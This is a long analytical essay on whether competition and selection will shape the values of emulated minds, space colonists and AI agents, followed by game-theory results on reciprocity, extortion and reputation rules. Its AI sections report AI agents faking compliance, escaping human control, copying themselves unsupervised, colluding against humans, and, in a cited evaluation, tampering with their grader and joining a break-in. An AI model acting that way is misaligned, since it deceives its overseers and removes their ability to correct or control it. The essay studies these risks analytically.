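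Whether competition favors concern for those who cannot repay is harder to judge. Humans in Hanson's em era can't earn wages, but those who own stock or land grow rich quickly, even as their fraction of the world's wealth shrinks. Hanson compares them to retirees, whom people today rarely kill or rob. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) complained that Hanson's book hides this good news by giving humans only about 2 percent of its pages.

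The good news depends on ems respecting human property. In 1994 Hanson explained why they might by comparing them to short people, who don't get together one night and kill all the tall ones because they know that blond people might be next, and because some of their best friends are tall. He therefore wanted ems to live, trade and borrow under the same institutions as everyone else, and warned against treating them as property. The argument works best when the groups overlap and nobody can be sure of staying on the winning side. But ems would know they weren't humans. If they didn't need human goodwill, humans would be close to the position of Hume's weak creatures, who can hope for gentle treatment but can't demand justice.

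### Colonists who spend everything on speed

Hanson (1998) describes his harshest case of selection in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, where he models colonists who spread from star to star by sending out "seeds" that can each start a new colony. He assumes that nobody can enforce property rights over an unclaimed star, so whoever arrives first gets it. He also assumes that colonists differ in their values, that colonies act independently, and that the race has gone on for a long time.

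If a colony launches *N* seeds and one in *A* survives the trip on average, it founds *G* = *N*/*A* new colonies. Suppose each colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives, so *G* is 2 and the number of colonies doubles every generation. Some colonists then fly faster and lose more seeds on the way, so only one in 900 survives. They still grow, since *G* is about 1.1, and they reach the next stars first. Others can beat them by flying faster still. The race settles down only when *G* falls to 1, with every colony at the front launching a huge number of seeds of which one survives.

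Anything a colony spends on purposes other than expansion slows it down, and slower colonies fall behind the front. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and moves on. In a later account for general readers, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he writes that the leading colonists spend little on luxuries and neglect what happens to a place after their seeds have left. This neglect harms whoever might have lived there later, and future people can't do anything for the colonists in return. Honesty would hardly matter at the front, because colonists there would have few dealings with each other.

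The model depends on the rule that the first to arrive takes everything. If colonists could agree on claims before setting out, and enforce them, they would have no reason to race. Hanson presents the model as one possibility among many. In 2008 he estimated at least a 5 percent chance that its assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years. He also thinks that even these colonists could find value, nobility and happiness in their lives.

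### Descendants who want descendants

Hanson has expected selection to change values since his 1994 paper. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he predicts that with enough further selection, our descendants, whether biological or artificial, will directly value having descendants of their own. Evolution gave humans a jumble of desires that once led to descendants in particular surroundings. When surroundings change often, he argues, a simpler design works better, in which a mind knows it wants descendants and works out how to get them. If mobs punished anyone who broke their rules, selection would favor pleasing the mob, but only as a means to more descendants.

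This would threaten all three yardsticks, though not always visibly. An agent of the kind Hanson predicts would be honest and fair to strangers wherever that helped its lineage, but only for that reason, like the merchant who returns an overpayment only because customers talk. It would also lack the spillover that leads people to help an injured dog, since it could tell which kindnesses brought no return. Hanson allows that the pursuit of descendants might also serve other values in some settings, but he thinks such settings would be hard to preserve for long.

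Hanson argues that someone who generously builds a useful bridge, and whose own line reproduces less as a result, makes bridge-builders rarer. He asks whether civilization is better off with more such acts today and fewer later. This reasoning depends on people learning generosity mainly from their ancestors. If others admire and copy the bridge-builder, as they copied successful players in the helping game, the habit can spread even if the builder has no descendants. Hanson replies that selection will also act on how readily people copy those outside their own line.

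Since 2024 Hanson has written extensively about what he calls cultural drift, and in that work he worries that selection has become too weak. He argues that the world's cultures have grown fewer, richer and more alike, so a society can adopt harmful values without quickly failing, and that falling birth rates are a result. Bostrom also starts from the gap between what people want and what would make them multiply, but he wants to protect that gap, because most of what people enjoy doesn't help them multiply.

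### How bad would it be?

Hanson judges the em world a success by the number of creatures who find their lives worth living. He notes that most humans before industry, and almost all animals, also lived at subsistence level. Ems would not suffer hunger, sickness or pain, and would spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, he also denies that low pay is slavery, since most poor people in history were not slaves and did not live like them.

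Hanson expects ems to be happy partly because productive people tend to be happier today. Bostrom's answer is that what makes a human productive may be weak evidence about a mind whose owner can set its mood. Ems' own reports of happiness are also difficult to rely on, because by Hanson's account selection favors ems that value life even when it is hard. Their contentment might be real, but a process that copies only the contented would produce satisfied workers under almost any conditions.

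Much of the disagreement arises because Bostrom and Hanson describe different stages. Hanson's ems stay human because nobody understands brains well enough to rearrange them, and he says it is hard to predict what happens once somebody does. Bostrom's outsourcers exist after that point. Alexander thinks that once minds can edit themselves and each other, intense competition must eliminate love, art, family and everything else that doesn't help them compete. Caplan suspects that the stages would differ less than Hanson supposes, because employers would choose robot-like people to copy from the start.

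Hanson also asks critics to consider how this future would look to those living in it before rejecting it. Foragers disapproved of farmers, and farmers of industrial workers, and he compares people who recoil from their descendants to parents who disown a child over an opinion. His warning is fair when the differences concern religion, working hours or family life, where the three yardsticks don't rank one way of life above another. It has less force when the new way of life harms others, because contentment with that life doesn't justify the harm, as it didn't for planters who owned slaves.

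### Would global control be worse?

Bostrom considers two ways to save minds that live for more than work. The first is to stop ruthless competitors from appearing. He argues that nobody could do this reliably, because minds change as they learn and combine, and some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to multiply. The second is to change which minds competition favors. A government could tax outsourcing and use the money to subsidize whole, conscious minds.

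Bostrom doubts that a free market alone would protect such minds. Stronger agents might rob them or buy favorable laws, and their own tastes might change. Everyone might also want them to exist in the distant future but leave others to pay for it. A country that subsidized them alone would fail too, since the subsidies would reduce its output and rivals without them would outgrow it. It might foresee this and drop the policy early. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own rule. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that enforced itself. *The singularity as cognitive decoupling* (2023) makes a similar case for AI populations, with a single aligned system as the ideal and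 a number of small models as the next best option.

Hanson agrees that only a strong government over the whole civilization could stop the process, but he thinks the drawbacks would be too great. Such a government would have to hold back change, and a civilization that stood still in a changing universe might slowly decay. He also points out that selection would continue under any government that decided who could reproduce, but it would favor those best at winning the government's approval. If Bostrom's singleton subsidized conscious minds, for instance, unconscious ones would gain by passing for conscious.

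Bostrom accepts that a singleton would have to police its own affairs closely enough to stop internal challenges, and that it could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Merchants at the Champagne fairs could take their business elsewhere once the French crown began robbing them, but no one under a singleton would have anywhere else to go.

Hanson argues that a central power could restrain colonists only while the region around Earth was still growing and innovating fast enough to overtake those who broke the rules. Once that growth slowed and enough colonists were far away, threats and rewards would no longer restrain them. People would therefore have to decide whether to establish such a power before they knew how badly competition would turn out, and a singleton founded that early would have to rely on its founders' judgment about which values to protect.

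## Will AI values be shaped by natural selection or by human choice?

An upload in Hanson's world decides for itself whether to have copies, whereas today companies choose which AI models to train, sell and retire, and customers choose which ones to pay for. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition, more than these choices, will determine which values AIs have, and that it will favor agents that deceive, gather power and care little about humans.

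### Three conditions for natural selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population differ (variation), later members resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants spread faster than others (differential fitness). Hendrycks thinks AI agents easily meet all three.

He expects many different agents because armies, companies and private users want different things and will adapt agents to suit themselves. Developers build new models out of old ones, and even when they train from scratch they reuse data and designs that worked before. Buyers will adopt some agents far more widely than others.

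Useful agents spread, but so might agents with less welcome traits. An agent that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is. Companies also tend to keep agents they have built into their daily operations, because switching them off is a nuisance. Hendrycks also imagines one firm that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some things that are profitable but illegal. If it judges the risks well, it earns more, and other firms copy it.

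Hendrycks calls such agents selfish in a technical sense. Behavior is selfish if it helps an agent's own information spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. An agent can be selfish by putting people out of work, even if it has no concept of a person, or by neglecting humans while treating other AIs generously. His conclusion is therefore easier to reach than it sounds, since even a perfectly obedient program that replaces a clerk may count as selfish.

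### How fast a trait spreads

George Price, who helped to define evolutionarily stable strategies, also found a general equation for how selection changes a population:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / *w̄*

- *z* is how much of a trait an agent has. For a trait that agents either have or lack, *z* is 1 or 0, and the average, z̄, is the share of agents that have it.
- Δz̄ is the change in that average from one round to the next.
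- *w* is the number of copies an agent leaves in the next round, and *w̄* is the average number.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance between copies and the trait. It is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies.
- Δ*z* is the difference between an agent and its copies, and E(*w* × Δ*z*) averages this difference over all agents, giving more weight to those with more copies. It is zero if every copy is perfect.

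Suppose half of all agents cut corners, and each leaves 1.2 copies for every 1.0 that the others leave. The average is 1.1 copies. The covariance between cutting corners and the number of copies is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing this by the average gives about 0.045, so the share of corner-cutters rises from 50 to 54.5 percent in one round. After ten rounds, they outnumber the others by 1.2¹⁰ to 1, or about 6.2 to 1, and make up 86 percent of the population.

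If developers train the habit out of one in ten of the corner-cutters' copies, the part of the equation for imperfect copying becomes 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) / 1.1, or about −0.055, which slightly outweighs the gain from faster copying. The share of corner-cutters falls a little each round and settles at 40 percent. To eliminate the habit, developers would have to remove it from at least one in six of those copies every round.

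People could also refuse to copy agents that cut corners, which would remove the advantage. The equation applies in all these cases, but it doesn't specify who or what determines *w*, and most of the disagreement with Hendrycks is about that. He thinks the only open question is how strong selection pressure will be, and he expects it to be strong because AI generations are short and companies and countries compete hard.

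### Cooperation that leaves humans out

Biologists have several explanations of how cooperation survives even though a player always does better by refusing to help in a single round of the helping game. Hendrycks asks whether the mechanism in each explanation would lead AIs to treat humans well.

An agent may help those who have helped it (direct reciprocity) or those with a good reputation (indirect reciprocity). Both depend on the other party having something to offer. An AI about as capable as a person might gain from exchanging favors with people, but one far more capable would gain little. Hendrycks illustrates this gap by noting that humans rarely cooperate with ravens. AIs, however, would still have plenty to offer one another.

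Kin selection favors helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. AIs would have much more in common with other AIs than with humans, who are more closely related to cows than to AIs. Group selection favors groups whose members make sacrifices for each other, as in Turchin's account of war. But a group of AIs would benefit from including humans only if the humans made it stronger, and it might treat outsiders badly. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their troop but attack outsiders without mercy. Kinship and group loyalty might therefore make AIs hostile to humans, whereas reciprocity would merely leave them indifferent.

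Moral reasoning looks more hopeful. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that people gradually extended their concern from family and tribe to other nations and races, and a very intelligent AI might go further. Hendrycks replies that moral reasoning would protect humans only if reason could discover moral truths, those truths were good for humans, and AIs acted on them.

He doubts the second as much as the others. An AI that wanted to maximize pleasure might replace humans with digital minds that get more pleasure from the same energy. An AI that followed Kant wouldn't lie to people or kill them, but it might do little to help them live well. John Rawls asked people to design a society without knowing their place in it. Few who try this consider that they might be born as cows, and AIs might leave humans out in the same way.

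Hendrycks's argument allows for AIs that deal honestly with each other on a huge scale but show no concern for those who can't repay them, which would include most humans. He makes a strong case that reciprocity wouldn't protect humans, because they would lose their bargaining power. His argument about morality is weaker, and shows only that nobody should count on AIs being moral.

He puts more hope in better training incentives, something like an artificial conscience, and a coalition of AIs and humans that could restrain any agent seeking too much power. The coalition would fail if one agent became stronger than all the others combined, or if its AI members colluded against the humans.

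### AI as a domesticated species

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and this ruthless selection produced a meek and obedient animal. The three conditions don't specify who does the selecting, but Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's conclusion about selfishness follows only if nobody does. So far, people have decided which models to develop and release.

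Boudry and Friederich think AI development is a poor example of Darwinian evolution in other ways too. Developers borrow ideas from rival companies, which mixes the lines of descent, and they make large changes on purpose, with some idea of what will happen.

Domestication doesn't always make an animal safe. Some breeders wanted vicious dogs and got them, and an army might want lethal AI. The result therefore depends on what the breeders want, and AI's breeders are mostly companies and governments with rivals. For this reason, Hendrycks sees little point in separating natural from artificial selection. If a company has to pick the most competitive model to stay in business, he thinks, competition determines its choice. As evidence, he cites the move from chess programs whose rules anyone could inspect to neural networks that their makers don't fully understand. Developers gave up transparency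 because the new systems performed better.

Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power both became safer while companies competed. Passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous, regulators set standards, and courts make companies pay damages. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They admit that AI can go wrong in many more ways than a reactor can and is harder to understand. But farmers bred crops for thousands of years without understanding genes, and although some of their potatoes turned out poisonous, they never produced a crop that sought power.

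The aviation precedent works best for harms that fall on the customer. Passengers care about safety because they can die in crashes. If an agent cheats a stranger on its owner's behalf, the owner may never find out, or may be pleased. Regulation and lawsuits might deter this, but consumer choice alone would favor agents that serve their owners over agents that give strangers equal concern.

### Would people choose AIs that please them?

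In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen complained in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks had reached extreme conclusions without a formal model. Such models are common in biology and economics, and Cowen wanted one with two simple assumptions. The first was that people, at least early on, will copy and recommend the AIs that please them. Few people look for ruthless employees, so they probably wouldn't look for ruthless assistants either. The second was that people can design contracts that reward AIs for good work, as they do with other people. If the AIs shirked completely, people might stop investing in them.

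Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a biological version of the argument about pleasing people. Natural selection has given living things a drive to keep themselves going. An AI system produces answers for somebody else, and if the power fails, it stops and does nothing to get the power back. People select AI for its usefulness, so Heylighen expects it to be submissive or sycophantic rather than selfish. He worries less about selfish AI than about chatbots that have encouraged paranoid or suicidal users in their beliefs.

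The objection that AI agents lack a survival drive doesn't fully answer Hendrycks's argument, because an agent that is hard to switch off will outlast others whether or not it wants to survive. Human choice can also spread bad values. Flattery is dishonest, so if customers prefer agents that tell them what they want to hear, their choices will spread dishonesty even without natural selection.

### A model of humans and AI evolving together

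A detailed model of the kind Cowen had wanted finally appeared in November 2026, though it doesn't include contracts. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when selection would favor "aligned" AI behavior, by which they mean behavior that benefits humans.

Their unit is an instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a model. Each round is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year, so the ten rounds of the corner-cutting example would take two and a half to ten years. In each round, an instance either provides a service to humans, which reduces its normal growth by a fraction *c*, or devotes everything to its own growth.

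With probability *p*, a round brings a shock, such as a hardware failure or a software flaw shared by all of a lineage's instances. Humans then help to restore the damaged lineage, restoring an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. Lo and Zhao call *s* the targeting accuracy. If *s* is 1, humans restore every aligned instance and no self-directed ones, and if it is 1/2, they are equally likely to restore either kind.

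| Average copies left by an instance | Normal round | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | *m*(1 − *c*) | *s* × *h*<sub>H</sub> + *h*<sub>A</sub> |
| Self-directed | *m* | (1 − *s*) × *h*<sub>H</sub> + *h*<sub>A</sub> |

Here *m* is normal growth, *h*<sub>H</sub> is what human repair adds, and *h*<sub>A</sub> is what the lineage can restore without help.

Serving humans works like insurance in this model. Growth multiplies from round to round, so a lineage that grows quickly for years can still lose everything in one bad round. A lineage may do best in the long run if some of its instances give up a little growth in normal times to earn human help after a shock. The share of aligned behavior that selection favors is

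*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub>)/(2*s* − 1),

or the nearest of 0 and 1 if the result falls outside that range. The insurance is worth more if shocks are common and service is cheap, which is the *p*/*c* part. It is worth less if humans often repair the wrong instances, or if the lineage can repair itself.

Suppose a shock comes once in fifty rounds on average, service costs 10 percent of growth, and AIs can't repair themselves. With perfect targeting, selection favors aligned behavior 20 percent of the time. At 95 percent accuracy this falls to about 15 percent. The minimum accuracy for any alignment at all is

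*s*<sub>min</sub> = [(1 − *p*) × *c* × (1 + *h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub>) + *p*] / [(1 − *p*) × *c* + 2*p*],

which comes to 0.118/0.138, or about 86 percent. Below that, lineages that ignore humans win. And if AIs could do even a fifth as much repair as humans can, no accuracy would be high enough.

Those figures assume that humans help only after disasters. If humans also reward good behavior in normal rounds, selection favors full alignment once (2*s* − 1) × *B* is at least *c*, where *B* is the reward as a fraction of normal growth. With 90 percent accuracy and *c* still at 10 percent, a reward of 12.5 percent is enough. This supports Cowen's side of the argument, since regular rewards for good behavior promote alignment far more than occasional help after disasters.

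But someone has to check which AIs deserve the reward. This takes effort, and people who never check may benefit anyway. Lo and Zhao find that if the benefits are shared equally, people who check do worse than those who don't, until nobody checks and alignment disappears. The law merchant model avoids this problem because only traders who have checked their partner can complain. In Lo and Zhao's model, a private benefit from checking can also keep people doing it, but only if the benefit is large enough and enough people already check.

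### How much alignment would humans need?

Selection might favor some alignment and still not enough for humans to survive. To study this, Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises human population growth by an amount β<sub>+</sub> and self-directed activity lowers it by β<sub>−</sub>, and that both effects get stronger as AIs become more numerous relative to humans. The share of aligned behavior that humans need is then

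*f*<sub>req</sub> = (β<sub>−</sub> − γ/Λ) / (β<sub>+</sub> + β<sub>−</sub>),

where γ is human growth without AI and Λ is the greatest influence AI could ever have. If AIs can outgrow humans without any human help, both populations keep growing as long as selection favors more alignment than *f*<sub>req</sub>. If it favors less, the human population shrinks toward zero. Suppose help and harm are equally strong and AI's influence has no upper limit. Humans then need at least half of AI behavior to be aligned, and the 20 percent in the earlier example would fall far short.

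AIs that couldn't repair themselves would be much less dangerous. As the human population fell, humans would become unable to repair them, the next shocks would shrink the AI population, and the harm to humans would ease. Under these assumptions, such AIs can't drive humans to extinction. If AIs can repair themselves, the outcome can depend on chance. In 52 percent of 1,000 simulations that began in the same state and differed only in their shocks, humans got onto a path of lasting growth within ten human generations.

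Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, and Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They also assume that self-directed AI harms humans, and they leave out the companies that now do much of the selecting. The model is more useful for showing what alignment depends on than for predicting how aligned AI will be.

### What would take people out of the process

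Boudry and Friederich concede that when domestic animals escape and breed on their own, they go feral and natural selection takes over again. The two philosophers agree with Hendrycks that the result could be a grave danger if AIs began copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) returned to the argument after the biologist Eörs Szathmáry and two colleagues published a paper on the subject.

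AIs could escape human control gradually. House cats live with people and eat their food, but most choose their own mates, so many biologists regard them as only partly domesticated. AIs could end up in a similar position if companies kept paying for the electricity while AIs decided which successors to train. Boudry and Friederich suggest that such AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. But the plans would follow the AIs' values, and AIs with different plans could still compete over whose successors spread.

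People could also lose the ability to tell good agents from bad ones while still choosing between them. A clever agent might work out what its designers are looking for and fake it. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent would do this only if it were already selfish, so the objection is circular. They add that natural selection would be the cause only if the selfishness built up over many generations without designers stopping it.

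Lo and Zhao's work on human control weakens the first reply. They suppose that humans penalize any agent they judge to be self-directed by cutting the number of copies it can leave, but that one in ten of these judgments is wrong. Real compliance reduces an agent's growth by 10 percent, faking it by 15 percent, and escaping human control by 20 percent. The table shows each type's growth as a fraction of its growth without these reductions or penalties.

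| Penalty | Openly self-directed | Compliant | Faking compliance | Escaping control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30 percent | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90 percent | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

A weak penalty leaves self-directed agents ahead. A very harsh one favors fakers, because honest agents are sometimes penalized by mistake and fakers never are. In this example, compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. Fakers can win without any agent having a secret plan, as long as faking is possible and some designs happen to do it.

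People rely on tests to decide which AI agents to keep, and agents have already attacked such tests. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents had not gone feral, since a break-in is not reproduction.

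AIs might also come to need people less. In the model, once a lineage gets more protection from its own repair systems than from serving humans for the same resources, selection abruptly eliminates that service, even if humans target their help perfectly. Growth alone can have a similar effect, because a fixed amount of human help is divided among more instances.

Good values could disappear quickly once people stop controlling which AIs spread and no longer favor the aligned ones. If alignment reduced growth by 5 percent per round, the ratio of fully aligned agents to self-directed ones would fall to roughly 8 percent of its starting value after 50 rounds, or about one human generation. But selection could continue to favor alignment even after direct control ended if people could still reward the right agents accurately.

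## Which norms of reciprocity survive when actions are recorded and remembered?

People can reward good conduct only if they know about it, and among humans much of it goes unseen. A program can log everything it does, keep the log indefinitely and let others read it. Game theorists have studied how memory and reputation affect cooperation, often with the helping game, in which one player gives up 1 point so that another gains 3. Their players are abstract, so even where the mathematics is certain, we can only infer that the results apply to AI agents.

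### How much memory does cooperation need?

Direct reciprocity, or returning favors, works only if players may meet again. Suppose that after each round the same two players meet again with probability *w*. The simplest reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which helps in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. The average game lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds, so two tit-for-tat players earn 2/(1 − *w*) each. A player who always refuses gets 3 from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing afterward. Refusing is therefore the worse choice if

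2/(1 − *w*) > 3, which means *w* > 1/3.

Indirect reciprocity relies on reputation instead. The players may never meet again, but each knows the other's reputation with probability *q*. A reciprocal player helps everyone except known refusers. Two such players earn 2 each when they meet. A refuser earns 3 only if the partner hasn't heard about earlier refusals, which averages 3(1 − *q*). Refusing is worse if

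2 > 3(1 − *q*), which means *q* > 1/3.

Nowak's *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006) derives both conditions for any cost *c* and benefit *b*. In each case the probability must exceed *c*/*b*. These results are theorems, but they assume that nobody makes mistakes and compare reciprocal players only with players who always refuse. Nowak calls the conditions necessary. If tit-for-tat can't hold out against refusers, no other cooperative strategy can. Even if it can, a population in which everybody refuses is also stable as long as *w* is below 1.

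Better records would make it easier to escape that bad state. With Nowak's payoffs, reciprocal players in the helping game earn more than refusers once their share of the population exceeds (1 − *q*)/(2*q*), where *q* is the probability that a player knows another's reputation. This threshold is half the population if players know reputations half the time, and about 6 percent if they know them 90 percent of the time. With complete records the threshold is zero, so a few reciprocal agents could take over a population of refusers.

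### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been helping each other and one refuses by accident. In the next round the other retaliates while the first goes back to helping. Then the first retaliates in turn. They keep taking turns refusing and earn 3 and −1 alternately, so each averages 1 point per round instead of 2. Only another mistake can end this, and it could just as easily leave both refusing as helping.

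A more forgiving version, generous tit-for-tat, sometimes helps even after a refusal. Too much forgiveness would invite exploitation. A player who refuses once saves 1 point but, if the partner forgives with probability *g*, loses 3 points in the next round with probability 1 − *g*. If the two are certain to meet again, refusing brings no net gain as long as 3(1 − *g*) is at least 1, so the partner can safely forgive up to 2/3 of refusals. If they have only an even chance of meeting again, the limit falls to 1/3.

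Another strategy, win-stay lose-shift, repeats its last move if it earned at least 2 points and switches if it earned less. If one player accidentally refuses to help, that player earns 3 and refuses again, while the other earns −1 and switches to refusing. Both then earn 0 and switch back to helping. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak write in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (2018) that this strategy evolves in a wide range of conditions if cooperation is profitable enough and games last long enough. In the helping game, the players need at least an even chance of meeting again.

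However, win-stay lose-shift can lead players to exploit partners who always help. If a player using it accidentally refuses to help such a partner, the player earns 3 points, which counts as a win, and so keeps refusing. A player using tit-for-tat or generous tit-for-tat would go back to helping. All three strategies support cooperation among players who share them, but win-stay lose-shift leads players to treat partners who never retaliate much worse than the other two do.

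Complete logs would reduce the need for forgiveness, because an agent would never retaliate over something its partner didn't do. If there were no mistakes, strict and forgiving players would earn the same among cooperators. But when they met an occasional visitor who always refused, a strict player would lose 1 point once, while a player who forgives two refusals in three would also lose an average of 2/3 of a point in every later round. So selection would tend to remove forgiveness. However, logs can't prevent every mistake. If an agent tries to help and its server crashes, even a perfect log records that no help arrived. Agents that work in unreliable conditions would still gain from forgiving some refusals.

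### Does the longer memory win?

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that when two players repeat the same game indefinitely, an agent with a complete history gains no advantage from the extra memory against an opponent that remembers only the last round. For any strategy the agent uses, some short-memory strategy would give both players exactly the same scores against that opponent.

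The theorem covers a single pair of players, and memory can still matter in a population. *Conditional Cooperation with Longer Memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations that longer memory tends to promote cooperation, especially if players respond to the exact order of past moves. But *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022) found that players with a more complex set of strategies often lose to players with a simpler set. Everyone would do best if all used the complex set, but agents may leave the use of a good memory to others.

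### Extortion

Press and Dyson also discovered that one player can force an unfair division of the gains. The extortioner picks a fixed probability of helping after each possible outcome of the last round. In the helping game, these probabilities guarantee the extortioner twice the partner's average score:

| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extortioner helps |
|---|---|
| Both helped | 80 percent |
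| Extortioner helped, partner refused | 30 percent |
| Extortioner refused, partner helped | 50 percent |
| Both refused | 0 percent |

If the partner always helps, the extortioner averages 2.29 points per round and the partner 1.14. If the partner always refuses, both soon get nothing. The partner can earn more only by cooperating more, and each gain for the partner gives the extortioner twice as much. Press and Dyson proved that this two-to-one ratio holds whatever the partner does. In every simulation they tried, a partner that raised its own score step by step ended up always cooperating, though they didn't prove that this must happen.

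A partner who understands the situation can refuse to cooperate until the extortioner offers better terms. This works only if the extortioner responds to the refusal. An AI agent with fixed code could extort learning agents very effectively, since nothing they did would change its behavior. However, *Outlearning extortioners* describes "unbending" strategies against which an extortioner gets its highest score by offering a fair split.

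Two extortioners who meet get nothing. Each has guaranteed itself twice the other's score, which is possible only if both scores are zero. So extortion can beat every opponent and still fail to spread. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), the biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found that generous strategies replace extortion in large evolving populations. Generous players forgive refusals and sometimes accept a lower score than their partner. Extortion may even help cooperation start, because extortioners can drift into a population of refusers without losing to anyone, and more cooperative players can then displace them.

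Generosity loses this advantage in small populations. In a population of two, an extortioner might score 2.29 points to its partner's 1.14, and selection favors the higher scorer even though both would have earned more by splitting the gains fairly. Short games also favor those who try to beat their partners. According to Penn Arts & Sciences' *Biologists Find Evolution Favors Strategic Cooperation and Selfishness*, Stewart and Plotkin later found that selfish strategies can do better when the payoffs vary.

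In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), people played against extortionate or generous opponents. The extortioners outscored every person they played, but they earned less than the generous players did, because people gave up some of their own earnings to punish them. This resistance may not protect humans from AI. In another experiment that Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak review, people who knew they were playing a computer program cooperated just as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reports conditions in which extortion earned more than generosity.

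The same review describes players who could replace their partner every ten rounds, after which the replaced partner could no longer earn anything. These players learned to help much less while keeping their partners cooperative. An agent that can easily replace its trading partners would be in a similar position. And if a few huge lineages dominated the AI economy, as Hanson expects of his ems, there might be few enough competitors for rivalry to be advantageous.

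### Rules for judging others

Indirect reciprocity needs a rule for deciding who deserves a good reputation. In the simplest models, each player's reputation is either good or bad, and observers update it each time the player has a chance to help. Three well-known rules differ in how they judge the treatment of a recipient with a bad reputation.

| What the player did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
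|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

Under image scoring, a player's reputation depends only on whether they helped. Someone who refuses to help a cheat gets a bad reputation, so players have a reason to help cheats, and cheating goes unpunished. If the Maghribi merchants had judged each other this way, a merchant who turned away an embezzler would have damaged his own reputation. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later theoretical work found that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable once players make mistakes.

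The biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically through rules that let observers consider the player's own reputation as well as the recipient's. They found eight, the "leading eight", that keep cooperation high and resist invasion. Under all eight, helping a good recipient earns a good reputation, refusing one earns a bad reputation, and a good player may refuse a bad recipient without penalty. Simple standing and stern judging are two of the eight.

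Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018), in *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, asked whether more information would produce better rules. They let observers also consider the recipient's previous reputation, which made 65,536 rules possible. In their main simulations, 50 players started with random strategies and copied whoever did better. Helping took 1 point from the helper and gave the recipient 5. Only about 0.2 percent of the rules led players to help more than 90 percent of the time. The simplest of these was stern judging, which needs four logical terms (helped and good, or refused and bad), while the most complex rule needs 32. Simple standing no longer worked, because it lets players keep a good name while helping someone who is persistently bad.

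In other models, the rules themselves compete. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found in *Stern-Judging* that competition between groups led to stern judging. In *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022), groups hold their own opinions about who is good, and one rule eventually takes over the whole population. Which rule wins depends on how common each was at the start, but stern judging is the strongest competitor.

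Stern judging does well by the first two yardsticks. It rewards reliable conduct, and it treats any stranger in good standing as well as a friend. But anyone who helps an outcast becomes an outcast too. The rule punishes mercy because tolerating people who help cheats lets cheating return.

### When observers disagree

Most of these models assume that everyone agrees about who is good. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) simulated players who judge for themselves and sometimes misread what they see. Most of the leading eight norms became unstable. Even when one of them evolved, frequent errors could reduce cooperation considerably.

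Stern judging is especially fragile because every disagreement about one person becomes a disagreement about whoever chooses whether to help them. Suppose Ann helps Bob. An observer who thinks Bob is good now thinks well of Ann, and one who thinks Bob is bad condemns her. If Ann refuses to help, their judgments are reversed, so they still disagree. Now suppose two observers start in full agreement and update everyone's reputation once per round, and exactly one of them makes a mistake in 2 percent of cases. After 17 rounds they disagree about a quarter of the population. In the long run they disagree about half of it, as they would if they assigned reputations by tossing coins.

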